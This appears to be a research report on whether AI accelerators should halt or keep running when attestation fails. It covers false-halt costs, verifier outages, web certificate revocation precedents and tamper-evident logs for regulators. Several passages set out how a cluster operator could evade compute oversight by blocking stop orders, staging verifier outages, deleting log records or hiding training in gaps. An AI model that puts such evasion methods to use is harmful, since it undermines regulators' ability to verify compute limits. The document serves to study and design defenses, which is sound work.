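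For CPUs, Intel describes a manual way to create a grace period. The data-center operator downloads new verification collateral but delays loading it into the cache that verifiers consult. Machines without the latest security update can then keep passing against the old collateral while the operator installs the update. The drawback is that relying parties keep accepting machines with a flaw that Intel has already made public. Whoever runs the cache also decides how long the delay lasts, which creates a conflict of interest if the same company is being inspected.

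All these settings affect whether the next attestation succeeds. None of them lets a job continue for a fixed time after a failed attestation, or stops a job that has gone too long without attesting.

### From single servers to whole racks

The May 2026 release of NVIDIA's architecture supports confidential computing on one GPU or on all the GPUs of one host, depending on the model. A job spanning many hosts would run in many virtual machines, each with its own attestation. The relying party would have to decide how many attestation failures the job could tolerate.

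Newer hardware extends protection across an entire rack. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts the connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The article calls it the first rack to offer confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, the fast network that joins NVIDIA's GPUs. This is useful for large models because they are split across GPUs that constantly exchange data, which someone could otherwise intercept.

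A larger protected area could also make each failure affect more GPUs. At Intel's present limit of eight GPUs per request, a relying party would need nine requests to attest 72 GPUs, and could keep using the groups that passed if the job allowed it. If a future verifier returned one result for the whole rack and the key broker relied only on that result, a single GPU with outdated firmware could prevent the other 71 from receiving a key. NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for the May 2026 release includes no rack-scale system, so it sets no rule for a rack in which only some of the chips pass.

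## What false halts cost in a large cluster

A false halt happens when an accelerator stops because of a failed or missing attestation, even though nothing forbidden was happening. No operator appears to have published how often attestation wrongly fails in a training cluster, but several have published how often ordinary faults interrupt training. A false halt would interrupt a job in much the same way, so these figures make it possible to estimate how rare false failures must be for failing closed to be practical.

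### From one accelerator to the whole job

A fail-closed rule can apply to one accelerator, its server, its rack or the whole job. In synchronous training, even the narrowest rule usually interrupts the whole job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains why, drawing on experience at Meta. The software that carries data between GPUs typically needs a complete list of participants when it starts, and can't add or remove any afterwards. If one GPU fails, all the others have to reload the last checkpoint and rebuild their connections.

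Most of the restart time is spent on machines that never failed. Setting up connections took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. Returning all the machines and requesting a new set could take five minutes, so Meta kept a few spares ready to shorten the wait. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. At 100,000 GPUs, a restart took up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of engineering work to speed it up.

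Tightly linked groups of GPUs have also grown, from 8 GPUs to 72 in some recent designs. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) reports that a job built on large groups can lose nearly 10% of its training speed when only 0.1% of its GPUs have failed. Much of this loss occurs because a larger group is more likely to contain a failed GPU. At that rate, if failures are random, about 7% of 72-GPU groups contain at least one, compared with 0.8% of 8-GPU groups. Stopping a whole group for one failed attestation would have the same effect.

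The computing time lost to a false halt also depends on whether the rule removes the accelerator from the job or stops the job until that accelerator passes. If a spare is ready, the job restarts within minutes and somebody can examine the rejected accelerator later. Without a spare, thousands of accelerators might wait for a manufacturer to publish a missing reference value.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sometimes evicts a whole group of suspect machines without working out which one is faulty. ByteDance accepts losing some healthy machines because a precise diagnosis could leave many more GPUs idle. A relying party could handle a failed attestation similarly, by locking out the machine and letting the job continue on a spare. The spare would have to pass attestation too, so this doesn't help when the verifier is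 down.

Salpekar and colleagues go further and keep most of the job running during the repair. They divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a full copy of the model on thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others continue without it. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3. They checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

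An accelerator that stops should report why. Wan and colleagues usually take about a minute to detect a failure that produces a clear error message, but a job that hangs may produce no logs until it times out after 30 or 60 minutes. If an accelerator stopped without notifying the cluster's software, operators could spend longer finding it than replacing it.

### How often large jobs already stop

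Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analyzed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters. They estimate the average time between failures as

time between failures = 1 ÷ (number of servers × failures per server per day).

Kokolis and colleagues' larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs, which uses 2,048 eight-GPU servers, should fail about 13 times a day, or once every 1.8 hours. A job on 131,072 GPUs is projected to fail about every 14 minutes. They could check their projections only against jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs. Their smaller cluster had 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers per day, which would give a 16,384-GPU job about five hours between failures.

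Later figures are broadly similar. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job with about 32,000 GPUs, and a failure every 18 minutes with about 100,000 GPUs. *SPARe* (2026) extends the method of Kokolis and colleagues to a simulated system of 600,000 GPUs.

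| GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | Projection by Kokolis and colleagues |
| Up to 16,384 | 3.1 hours | Calculated from the Llama 3 count |
| About 32,000 | 2.5 hours | Calculated from the rate that Salpekar and colleagues report, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| About 100,000 | 18 minutes | Salpekar and colleagues |
| 131,072 | 14 minutes | Projection by Kokolis and colleagues |
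| 600,000 | 5 minutes | Projection in *SPARe* |

Failure frequency rises more between 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs than size alone would explain. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU cluster would fail about every 50 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* cites another estimate of 30 minutes for that size. Projections for the largest clusters could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

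In a large cluster, failures are frequent even when each part is very reliable. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a network link that lasts five years on average. A cluster with 100,000 of these links should have its first failure in less than half an hour.

Operators of moderately sized clusters have reduced lost training time to a few percent. A three-month ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on productive training, and Meta managed 95% to 97% on 32,000 GPUs. NVIDIA claims that hardware failures take up less than 1% of the time in its own training runs on fewer than 10,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, however, a 10-minute restart every 18 minutes would leave only 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that restarting one replica at a time would raise this to 80%.

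These losses are large enough that there is a market for software to avoid them. The startup Clockwork.io sells software that moves work from failing GPUs to spares, and promises customers a credit if the software handles fewer than 90% of training failures this way, according to Jander's *Clockwork.io Guarantees AI Training Uptime*. The company estimates that restarts can waste over $6 million of computing a year on 2,048 GPUs, though a high figure helps it sell the software.

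### The cost of independent false halts

Suppose first that false failures strike accelerators independently, and that each one interrupts the whole job. The share of the run lost is then approximately

share lost = accelerators × false-failure probability per check × checks per hour × hours lost per halt.

The first three terms give the number of false halts per hour, and the last gives the time each one wastes. NVIDIA calculates downtime similarly, by multiplying the number of errors by the time needed to detect and recover from each.

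Take 16,384 accelerators that attest every hour and a job that loses half an hour per halt. If 1 check in 100,000 fails falsely, the calculation is

16,384 × 0.00001 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.082,

or about 8% of the run. At 1 in a million, the loss falls to about 0.8%.

| False failures | Share lost with 16,384 accelerators | Share lost with 131,072 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 checks | 8.2% | 66% |
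| 1 in 1 million checks | 0.82% | 6.6% |
| 1 in 10 million checks | 0.08% | 0.66% |

The formula is accurate only for small losses. At a 66% loss, the larger cluster would have a false halt every 46 minutes, and some halts would occur before the job had recovered from the previous one.

With hourly attestation, a false-failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would cause nearly as many interruptions as all other causes combined. Meta's 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day come to about 1.2 per 100,000 GPU-hours, and false failures would add one more, an increase of more than 80%. Even at 1 in a million, checking 16,384 accelerators every five minutes instead of every hour would raise the loss from 0.8% to nearly 10%.

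Half an hour of lost time per halt is a reasonable assumption for a conventional job. Kokolis and colleagues find that larger jobs on Meta's research clusters typically save a checkpoint every hour, so an interruption loses half an hour of work on average. Restarting takes another 5 to 20 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues save a checkpoint every 100 steps, and each step takes about 20 seconds, so an interruption loses around 17 minutes of work on average. Restarting takes up to 10 more minutes.

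Better recovery can reduce the time lost to false halts as much as better attestation can. Wan and colleagues describe saving a checkpoint at every step with less than 0.9% overhead, so a halt loses almost no completed work. If each halt took three minutes instead of thirty, a cluster of 16,384 accelerators with a false-failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would lose about 0.8% of the run instead of 8%.

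Some false halts might also need no replacement hardware. *Leto* (2026) calls an interruption a "hardware-operable failure" if training can resume on the same machines without a reset or repair. It cites a finding that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs. A false halt caused by a brief verifier error would probably be a hardware-operable failure if the accelerator only paused. If the halt took a confidential GPU out of its ready state, the operator might have to reboot the virtual machine before resuming training.

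The formula leaves out the damage to other jobs. When a large job restarts on a shared cluster, it can push smaller jobs off the machines it needs. On their larger cluster, Kokolis and colleagues attribute 16% of the work lost through hardware failures to this effect. In one case, a 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times. An accelerator with a missing reference value could cause a similar loop if the scheduler kept returning it to the same job.

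Meta's experience with health checks gives some idea of what to expect from a new attestation check. Its research clusters test each server every five minutes for problems such as memory errors and missing file systems. The operators tuned these tests so that one failed during fewer than 1% of successfully completed jobs. That figure can't be converted into a false-failure rate for large training runs, because more than 90% of the jobs used less than one server, but it shows that operators need to calibrate such checks on real workloads. In spring 2024, Meta added a test for missing file systems, which soon became one of the main causes of failure on the larger cluster. Although the jobs still stop, Kokolis and colleagues think new checks mostly reveal faults that were already there.

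Meta also avoids stopping a job for every failed test. After a serious failure, such as an inaccessible GPU, it removes the server immediately and reschedules its jobs. After a less serious failure, the server finishes its current job before it goes for repair. An attestation system could likewise stop an accelerator immediately if its signature is invalid, but let it finish its current job and exclude it from the next one if its certificate has expired.

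### How few alarms would be real

Whether a halt is worth its cost depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be real. Bayes' rule gives the answer from three quantities: the share of checks in which someone has tampered with the accelerator (t), the probability that the check detects tampering (d), and the probability that it fails an untampered accelerator (f):

share of alarms that are real = (t × d) ÷ (t × d + (1 − t) × f).

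Suppose tampering is present in 1 of every 100 million checks, attestation detects 90% of it, and 1 check in a million fails without any tampering. Then only about 0.9% of alarms come from real tampering, and the rest are false.

A cluster of 16,384 accelerators that checks each one hourly takes about 254 days to make 100 million checks. In that time, it would have about 100 false halts and one case of tampering, which it would probably catch. If each false halt stopped the whole cluster for half an hour, the cluster would lose about 819,000 accelerator-hours. That might be well worth it if the tampering would have let someone steal a valuable model, but far too much if it was an employee experimenting with unapproved settings.

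Repeating a failed check mainly filters out transient faults. If false failures are independent, a healthy accelerator has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing again, while an altered one will probably fail every time, so two failures in a row almost certainly mean the accelerator has been altered. But false failures are often not independent, because a missing reference value or an expired certificate causes the same failure at every attempt.

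The calculation also uses a fixed rate of tampering, although people can change their behavior in response to the policy. If operators learn that the relying party ignores alarms because 99% are false, tampering becomes safer and probably more common. A strict policy might deter everybody, and then every alarm would be false even though the policy was working. A low share of real alarms is therefore weak evidence that a fail-closed rule is unnecessary.

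A determined operator can also lower the detection rate by choosing a method that attestation misses, or by sending no evidence. Bayes' rule with fixed rates works better for a model owner worried about occasional faults and opportunistic intruders than for a regulator checking a company that might have planned its evasion for months.

### When the verifier is down

A verifier outage affects every accelerator that needs an attestation result while it lasts, including the spares. One fault can therefore stop the whole cluster, so the formula for independent false halts doesn't apply.

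A service with 99.9% availability is down for 8.76 hours a year. If a cluster of 131,072 accelerators stops whenever the verifier does and has no grace period, it loses

131,072 × 8.76 = about 1.15 million accelerator-hours a year.

This is only 0.1% of the cluster's time, but it excludes the time lost to restarts, which depends on how many outages make up the downtime. The following figures assume that every outage stops the job and that each restart takes half an hour, including lost work.

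| Downtime in one year | Hours lost to restarts | Total accelerator-hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| One outage of 8.76 hours | 0.5 | 1.2 million |
| 100 outages of about 5 minutes | 50 | 7.7 million |
| 1,000 outages of about 32 seconds | 500 | 66.7 million |

The verifier has the same availability in every row, but the cluster loses over 50 times as much in the last row as in the first. An availability target is therefore a poor guide to the losses from failing closed unless it also limits the number of outages.

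The timing of the checks determines how many short outages interrupt jobs. If 131,072 accelerators spread their hourly checks evenly, about 36 of them attest every second. Even a one-second outage would make some of them fail, and one failure is enough to interrupt a synchronous job. If they all attested together on the hour, a five-minute outage would have only about an 8% chance of overlapping with the checks. But this would create the kind of burst described earlier, which the verifier would need 44 minutes to clear at 50 appraisals a second. Retrying for a minute or two before stopping would avoid many of these interruptions without concentrating the load.

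Google Cloud (2026) reports that a power failure at a London data center in October 2026 disrupted services for 6 hours and 8 minutes, which is 70% of the annual downtime that 99.9% availability permits. A cluster of 131,072 accelerators that relied on a verifier in the affected zone, with no backup, would have lost about 800,000 accelerator-hours even if its own site had power throughout.

The same outage shows why a backup verifier may not be enough. Google designs its regional services to survive the loss of one zone, but work moving out of the failed zone overloaded neighboring zones, and some services in the working zones depended on components in the failed zone. Two verifiers could also fail together if they shared a source of reference values, or if the second could not handle the first one's traffic.

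### Outages that somebody wants

Availability figures describe past faults and don't predict deliberate attempts to stop clusters. A competitor, an extortionist or a hostile government could have a motive to try. Under a strict fail-closed policy, an attacker could stop clusters without breaking into them, by flooding the verifier with traffic, disrupting the network in front of it, or getting someone to revoke a certificate that many accelerators need. If a regulator required all of a country's clusters to use one verifier, that verifier would be an especially attractive target.

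Short attacks on the verifier could keep a job from making any progress. Suppose a job saves a checkpoint once an hour, and an attacker takes the verifier down for one minute every 50 minutes. Each outage forces the job back to its last checkpoint before it can save another, even though the verifier is up 98% of the time. The attacker would not need to know the checkpoint schedule if the one-hour timer restarted with the job.

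The operator could respond by saving checkpoints more often, but each attack would still force a restart. The operator could also ask for permission to ignore the verifier during an attack, but that would give a dishonest operator a reason to stage one. A fail-open policy could also invite attacks on the verifier, because an attacker who wants to tamper with accelerators might take the verifier down to trigger the policy.

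### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota. Google has published a detailed report of an incident in which the service stopped the systems it was supposed to check. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces the report.

Google had added quota-checking code on 29 May. The code could not handle blank fields, but nothing exposed the flaw until 12 June, when someone inserted a policy that contained some. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the faulty code within 40.

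Recovery took longer in the largest regions. When the Service Control programs restarted, they all tried to read from the same database and overloaded it, because they had no randomized delays between attempts. One region needed up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. A verifier could be overloaded in the same way when thousands of stopped accelerators try to attest at once.

According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, Google reported that the outage did not directly affect existing infrastructure resources. Customers had trouble mainly when they needed a new request approved. This resembles a key broker that controls whether a job starts but does not affect running jobs. Repeated attestation would have spread the failure to running jobs too.

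Customers also struggled to find out what had happened. The same outage took down Google's status page, so Google didn't post its first report until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* records that Google blamed its identity and access service in its first update but traced the fault to Service Control in its final report. In a similar outage, a relying party might be unable to reliably tell a broken verifier from an attack for an hour or more.

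Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts so that the functionality "is isolated and fails open". If one check fails, the service should still handle requests. Google also said it would improve error handling, add randomized delays and roll out global changes gradually.

Google's promise is a useful precedent for verifier malfunctions, but it doesn't settle what an AI cluster should do, because the faulty code checked quotas. Some customers may use more than their share of computing if a quota check fails open for an hour, and Google can correct most of that later. A model owner cannot get its weights back if attestation fails open before a key release and they go to an altered machine.

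### Apple's slow certificate server

Apple's outage of 12 November 2020 shows that a system meant to fail open can still stop people from working. When a user opens an application on a Mac, macOS may check with an Apple server that the developer's certificate is still valid. If the Mac is offline, the application opens without the check. During the outage, many users could not open their applications for several hours (The Eclectic Light Company, *Last Week on My Mac*, 2020).

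The server was still reachable but had become extremely slow. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of contemporary reports, includes Jacopo Jannone's explanation that this made the Mac keep waiting for an answer instead of abandoning the check. Some users got their applications working again by disconnecting from the internet, because a missing connection triggered the fail-open rule and a slow one did not.

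A fail-open policy for AI clusters would need a deadline, because if the software waits indefinitely for the verifier, an accelerator can sit idle even though the policy allows it to continue. The deadline also has to be shorter than the training software's own timeout, or the job may fail before the policy takes effect. A better design would let the accelerator keep computing while the software waits for the verifier.

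Apple blamed a server misconfiguration that kept Macs from caching earlier responses, and a separate fault in its content delivery network. Developer Jeff Johnson found that Apple then appeared to increase the caching time from five minutes to half a day. As with NVIDIA's revocation cache, caching responses for longer reduces disruption from short outages but delays the effect of a revocation.

Apple also promised strong protection against server failures and a setting to turn the checks off. A year later, The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) found no sign of the setting, although there seemed to have been no further outages.

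A few weeks before the outage, Apple temporarily revoked a certificate belonging to HP, and HP's printer software stopped working on many Macs. A more reliable server would not have prevented this, because the checking service was working correctly but its information was wrong. A mistaken revocation of an accelerator certificate could halt healthy clusters in the same way, and every backup verifier would return the same answer.

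## Continuing with logs: what it permits and what review can catch

A fail-open policy would avoid most of these losses, but an operator who wants to escape a check could then cause a gap in attestation on purpose. How serious this is depends on what the operator can do during the gap and how much a reviewer can prove afterwards.

### The argument from silence

When a regulator uses attestation to check an operator, the case against fail-open has four steps:

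1. The operator controls which messages reach the chip.
2. It can therefore block an order to stop.
3. Under a fail-open policy, a chip that receives no message keeps running, just as if it had passed.
4. The check therefore constrains only operators who choose to answer it.

The first two steps come from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors and can restrict the chip. Even with this hardware, they consider a time-limited licence the only reliable remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, so it could block any stop signal. But it can't forge a licence, so a chip cut off from new licences stops when its current one expires. The third step follows from the definition of fail-open.

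The operator has less control if the verifier is on site. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the monitoring processor shares the chip's enclosure, and any attempt to tamper with it wipes the device's keys. If the operator cut the outside connection, the processor could presumably keep enforcing its existing rules, such as a cap on training size, but it couldn't receive notice of a new revocation or an order to stop this particular operator. An on-site verifier therefore weakens the argument much more when it is applied to standing rules than when it is applied to new decisions.

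The adversary may also be someone other than the operator, such as an intruder on rented GPUs who controls one virtual machine and can block its traffic. The operator still controls the switches and the power supply, and wants to keep its customer. If one machine stops attesting while its neighbors continue, the operator can isolate it by hand, so letting the other machines run adds little risk.

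A stop order also doesn't have to travel over the operator's network. A government with authority over the site can send officials or have the power company disconnect the site. Petrie and colleagues discuss a remote switch, which matters most when the chips are in another country or when physical enforcement would take too long.

The third step is true of the chip, but people can treat silence differently from a pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), notes that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation. Similarly, for chips that report their location, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden country if the measurements can't rule it out.

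The conclusion is therefore too strong. A fail-open check also constrains operators who expect to be penalized later for not responding. Whether this is enough depends on how much damage they can do before then. Web browsers have long experience with checks that an attacker can block.

### Soft-fail checks in web browsers

A website's certificate ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. If somebody steals the key, the certificate authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, but browsers then have to learn of the revocation. For years, many browsers checked by asking the authority's server through OCSP, the protocol that NVIDIA's verifier also uses. If no answer comes, a browser that "hard-fails" rejects the certificate, and one that "soft-fails" accepts it.

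Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained why browsers soft-fail in a post on his blog ImperialViolet, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012). Many networks that require a login, such as hotel Wi-Fi, use certificates on the login page but block access to the server that could confirm them. Certificate authorities also have outages. But an attacker who can intercept a user's connection to a website can usually block the revocation check too, so Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

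In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley considered several possible attackers. Someone running a fake Wi-Fi access point can block the check, as can a government that controls the cables into a country. An attacker who redirects a website's traffic may be unable to block the check, but can supply an old "not revoked" answer, which typically stays valid for days. The same attacker could also obtain new certificates for the site. Langley also didn't want every browser to hard-fail, because taking down one revocation server would then take down many websites, which would give attackers a reason to try.

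ImperialViolet (2014) disputes the claim that soft-fail protects a user who downloaded a revocation list before the attack began. Langley, a critic of soft-fail, made an exception for signed programs. An attacker who emails someone a malicious program usually can't intercept that person's internet traffic, so even a soft-fail check makes the attack harder.

Both situations can arise in an AI cluster. An employee who loads unapproved firmware onto a few machines, but has no access to the network equipment, is much like the person sending the email. A fail-open check will probably catch that employee. An operator that controls the whole site is closer to the owner of the fake Wi-Fi access point.

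Browser makers have since largely stopped relying on revocation checks made at the moment of connection. Chrome receives a list of selected revocations in advance and generally makes no online checks, according to Chromium, the open-source project behind it. Langley reasoned that an attacker would have to block the list continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of only during the attack.

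Firefox now has a more complete list. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a system that stores all revocations on the user's device, so the browser can check them without revealing which sites the person visits. It needs about 300 kilobytes of updates a day, according to Mozilla. Attack & Defense's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that CRLite reached desktop in Firefox 142 and Android in Firefox 145. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls for hard-fail "to the greatest extent possible". A local list makes hard-fail more practical because the browser doesn't have to wait for a server.

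An earlier attempt at hard-fail was the "Must Staple" marker, which the nonprofit certificate authority Let's Encrypt offered on its certificates. The marker required browsers to refuse a connection unless the website itself supplied a recent answer on whether its certificate had been revoked. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* says that very few customers requested the marker and that it never gained wide browser support. Popular web servers also handled these answers in ways that risked taking websites offline.

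Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 (Aas, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, 2025). Its main reason was privacy, since each OCSP request reveals to the certificate authority which website a visitor is opening. The weakness of soft-fail also made the service easier to give up. Ristić judged in *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025) that OCSP was no longer making anybody more secure. Google postponed the end of OCSP support at its own certificate authority to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

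Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. Mozilla gave the maximum as 398 days in August 2025, and de Wet reports on 45-day certificates in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*. A browser can reject an expired certificate without contacting a server, so a stolen key becomes useless once its certificate expires, even if nobody learns of the theft.

Only part of this experience carries over to AI clusters. Sending revocations in advance would help during an honest outage, but an operator can block updates on its own network for months. Permissions that expire work better against such an operator, because they run out unless they are renewed. But the operator of a large cluster has a known address and valuable property, so a regulator may be able to punish it for blocking a check, which a browser can't do. That makes logging more promising for clusters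 than soft-fail was for the web.

### How much computing fits into one gap

The danger of an unattested interval depends partly on how long the forbidden activity takes. For a rule about the size of a training run, the amount of computing possible is

operations = accelerators × useful operations per second × seconds.

Suppose a cluster has 131,072 accelerators, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In one day it can perform

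131,072 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 = about 4.5 × 10^24 operations.

The assumed speed is about 40% of an NVIDIA H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The newer B200 peaks at roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, so at the same 40% it would perform 9 × 10^14.

| Length of gap | Operations at the H100 rate | Operations at the B200 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.9 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^23 |
| 8.76 hours | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
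| 1 day | 4.5 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 week | 3.2 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| 45 days | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 |

Two legal thresholds help show how large these numbers are. O'Gara and colleagues cite US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report systems trained with more than 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Both thresholds were set to trigger duties for the developer, not to ban training.

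At the H100 rate, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in 2.2 days and 10^26 in 22 days. With B200s, it would reach the first in about 24 hours and the second in about 10 days. A 45-day permission, which is short for a web certificate, would be long enough to pass either threshold with either chip.

Ordinary outages allow much less computation. A service with 99.9% availability can be down for 8.76 hours a year. At the H100 rate, that is enough time for less than 2% of a run of 10^26 operations, so a regulator concerned only with runs of that size could let the cluster continue through all of it. For a run of 10^25 operations, the same hours would cover 17% with H100s and 37% with B200s, so the time allowed would have to shrink as chips got faster.

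A regulator also can't judge each gap separately. Training can stop at a checkpoint and resume later, so 530 one-hour gaps are about as useful to the operator as one 22-day gap. Even one short gap can matter, because an operator could openly use 9.8 × 10^25 operations and then pass 10^26 with half a day of hidden training.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a cheater could spread a training run over many sites. They also expect any fixed threshold to become harder to police as better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing. The calculations above therefore show how many operations fit into a gap at one site, but they are a weak guide to how capable the resulting model would be.

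Some violations take far less time than training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes, which someone could copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 160 seconds. An outage that is harmless under a rule on training size could therefore be long enough for someone to steal a model.

### Records that the operator cannot quietly edit

Logging can deter an operator only if the operator can't rewrite the log, which rules out an ordinary log file on the operator's server. A better arrangement is for the chip to sign each record with a key that the operator can't read, and for the records to be linked with hashes. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes.

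In a simple version, record number n contains

record(n) = [n, time, measurements, hash of record(n − 1)],

and the chip signs the whole record. Suppose the operator edits record 500. The chip's signature on it is no longer valid, and its hash no longer matches the one in record 501. To hide the edit, the operator would need the chip to sign new versions of record 500 and every record after it.

Deleting records from the end of the log is easier. If the chip has made 1,000 records and the operator deletes the last 100, the remaining 900 still form a valid chain. Baker and colleagues propose that the chip keep a count of its records in secure storage. When the verifier sends a fresh nonce, the chip returns a signed message containing the nonce and the count. A count of 1,000 would show that 100 records are missing, and the nonce would prevent the operator from reusing an older answer.

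The count must survive a loss of power and never go down. O'Gara and colleagues discuss how to build a component that keeps such a count, which they call a monotonic counter. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out with frequent writing. The chip could therefore save a fast-changing count once an hour, with a small capacitor to power a last save if the supply failed. Without a capacitor, it could round the count up at each boot. For rare events, it could burn one microscopic fuse per event, which would be hard to reverse.

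Current accelerators count memory accesses and arithmetic operations, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset those counters. Most of the logging described here would need new firmware or hardware before a regulator could rely on it.

### Checking the evidence after an outage

During a verifier outage, the chip can keep signing records and submit them when the verifier returns. The verifier then appraises them as it would have at the time. It is hard to prove when the records were made, because the chip can't get a new nonce while the verifier is down.

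The nonces from before and after an outage can limit when the records between them could have been written. Suppose the verifier issues a nonce at 14:00, fails, and issues another when it returns at 20:00. The chip includes the first nonce in record 200 and the second in record 260. Records 201 to 259 must have been written after 14:00, because each depends on the hash of the record before it. They must also have been written before the chip's reply with the second nonce, because record 260 depends on them. The reviewer can therefore place all 59 records within the outage.

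The exact times within those six hours depend on the chip's own clock. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might speed up or slow down such a clock by changing its environment or interfering with its power supply. For many purposes this doesn't matter, because the reviewer only needs to know that approved firmware ran throughout the outage.

A later review can be more accurate than a live check. If a chip ran new firmware before the manufacturer published the firmware's reference values, a reviewer can clear the chip once the values appear. If the manufacturer discovers a firmware flaw in March, the reviewer can search January's records for every chip that ran the flawed version. A live check would have passed those chips, and they would be hard to find without stored records.

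These records take up little space. If each of 131,072 accelerators produced a 10-kilobyte record every hour, the cluster would produce about 31 gigabytes a day. But the records would show only which firmware and settings the chips used, and a chip with approved firmware can still train a forbidden model.

Recording the work itself is much harder. Baker and colleagues estimate that a device storing all the data that passes between chips or servers would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. They suggest recording random samples or processing the data as it passes, but they consider reconstructing what a cluster was doing from such data an unsolved problem.

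Petrie and colleagues propose signed "receipts" instead. Each chip's monitoring processor would record how much computation the chip contributed to an intermediate result. The processors would then add up the contributions and report, for example, that a model used fewer operations than the limit. The regulator would learn whether the developer had complied without seeing the model or the exact total.

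### Gaps that somebody has to explain

A verifier outage need not leave a gap in the record, because the chip may still be signing evidence. A reviewer who sees only "attestation unavailable" in a log can't tell whether the chip was doing so, and the difference is important.

| Situation | What the reviewer later has | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier down, chip still signing | A complete chain of records | Which firmware ran during the outage, if the chip is sound |
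| Chip switched off | No new records and no rise in its counters | The chip was probably idle, if power readings agree |
| Operator deleted records | A count higher than the number of records | How many records are missing, but not what they contained |
| Chip ran unapproved firmware | No valid records, and perhaps a rise in power use | Something ran, but not which job |

In the first situation, a fail-open policy does little more than delay the check. If the evidence passes when the verifier returns, nobody needs to investigate the operator further. If it fails, the reviewer at least knows which chips were affected and when.

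An interval with no evidence is harder to interpret, because a chip that was switched off can look like one that ran something secret. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to tell them apart. A protected counter could count the clock cycles in which the chip runs without approved firmware. The verifier could also give the chip a password at boot, which the chip would store in memory that loses its contents without power. If the chip can still return the password later, it has stayed on. Electricity meters outside the chip could provide a separate check.

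A reviewer can also add up the accelerator-hours that verified records don't cover. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of its chips' work and shows that too few hours are left over for a violation. At the H100 rate assumed above, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million accelerator-hours. A cluster of 131,072 accelerators has about 94 million in 30 days. If verified records cover 90% of them, the remaining 9.4 million are far too few for such a run.

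The leftover hours accumulate, though. An operator that left 10% of its hours unexplained every month would have enough for the forbidden run in the eighth month. The reviewer therefore needs a running total across every cluster the operator could use. Scher and Thiergart caution that showing that too few hours remain for such a run is not easy, because most ways of identifying a chip's work are uncertain.

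Honest operators will have gaps too. At the failure rate projected earlier for a cluster of this size, hardware failures would interrupt the job about 100 times a day, and many of those interruptions would involve a reboot or a replacement chip. The reviewer could not investigate each one in depth, and would probably have to accept routine explanations for short gaps, spot-check some, and concentrate on gaps that were long, frequent or limited to particular jobs.

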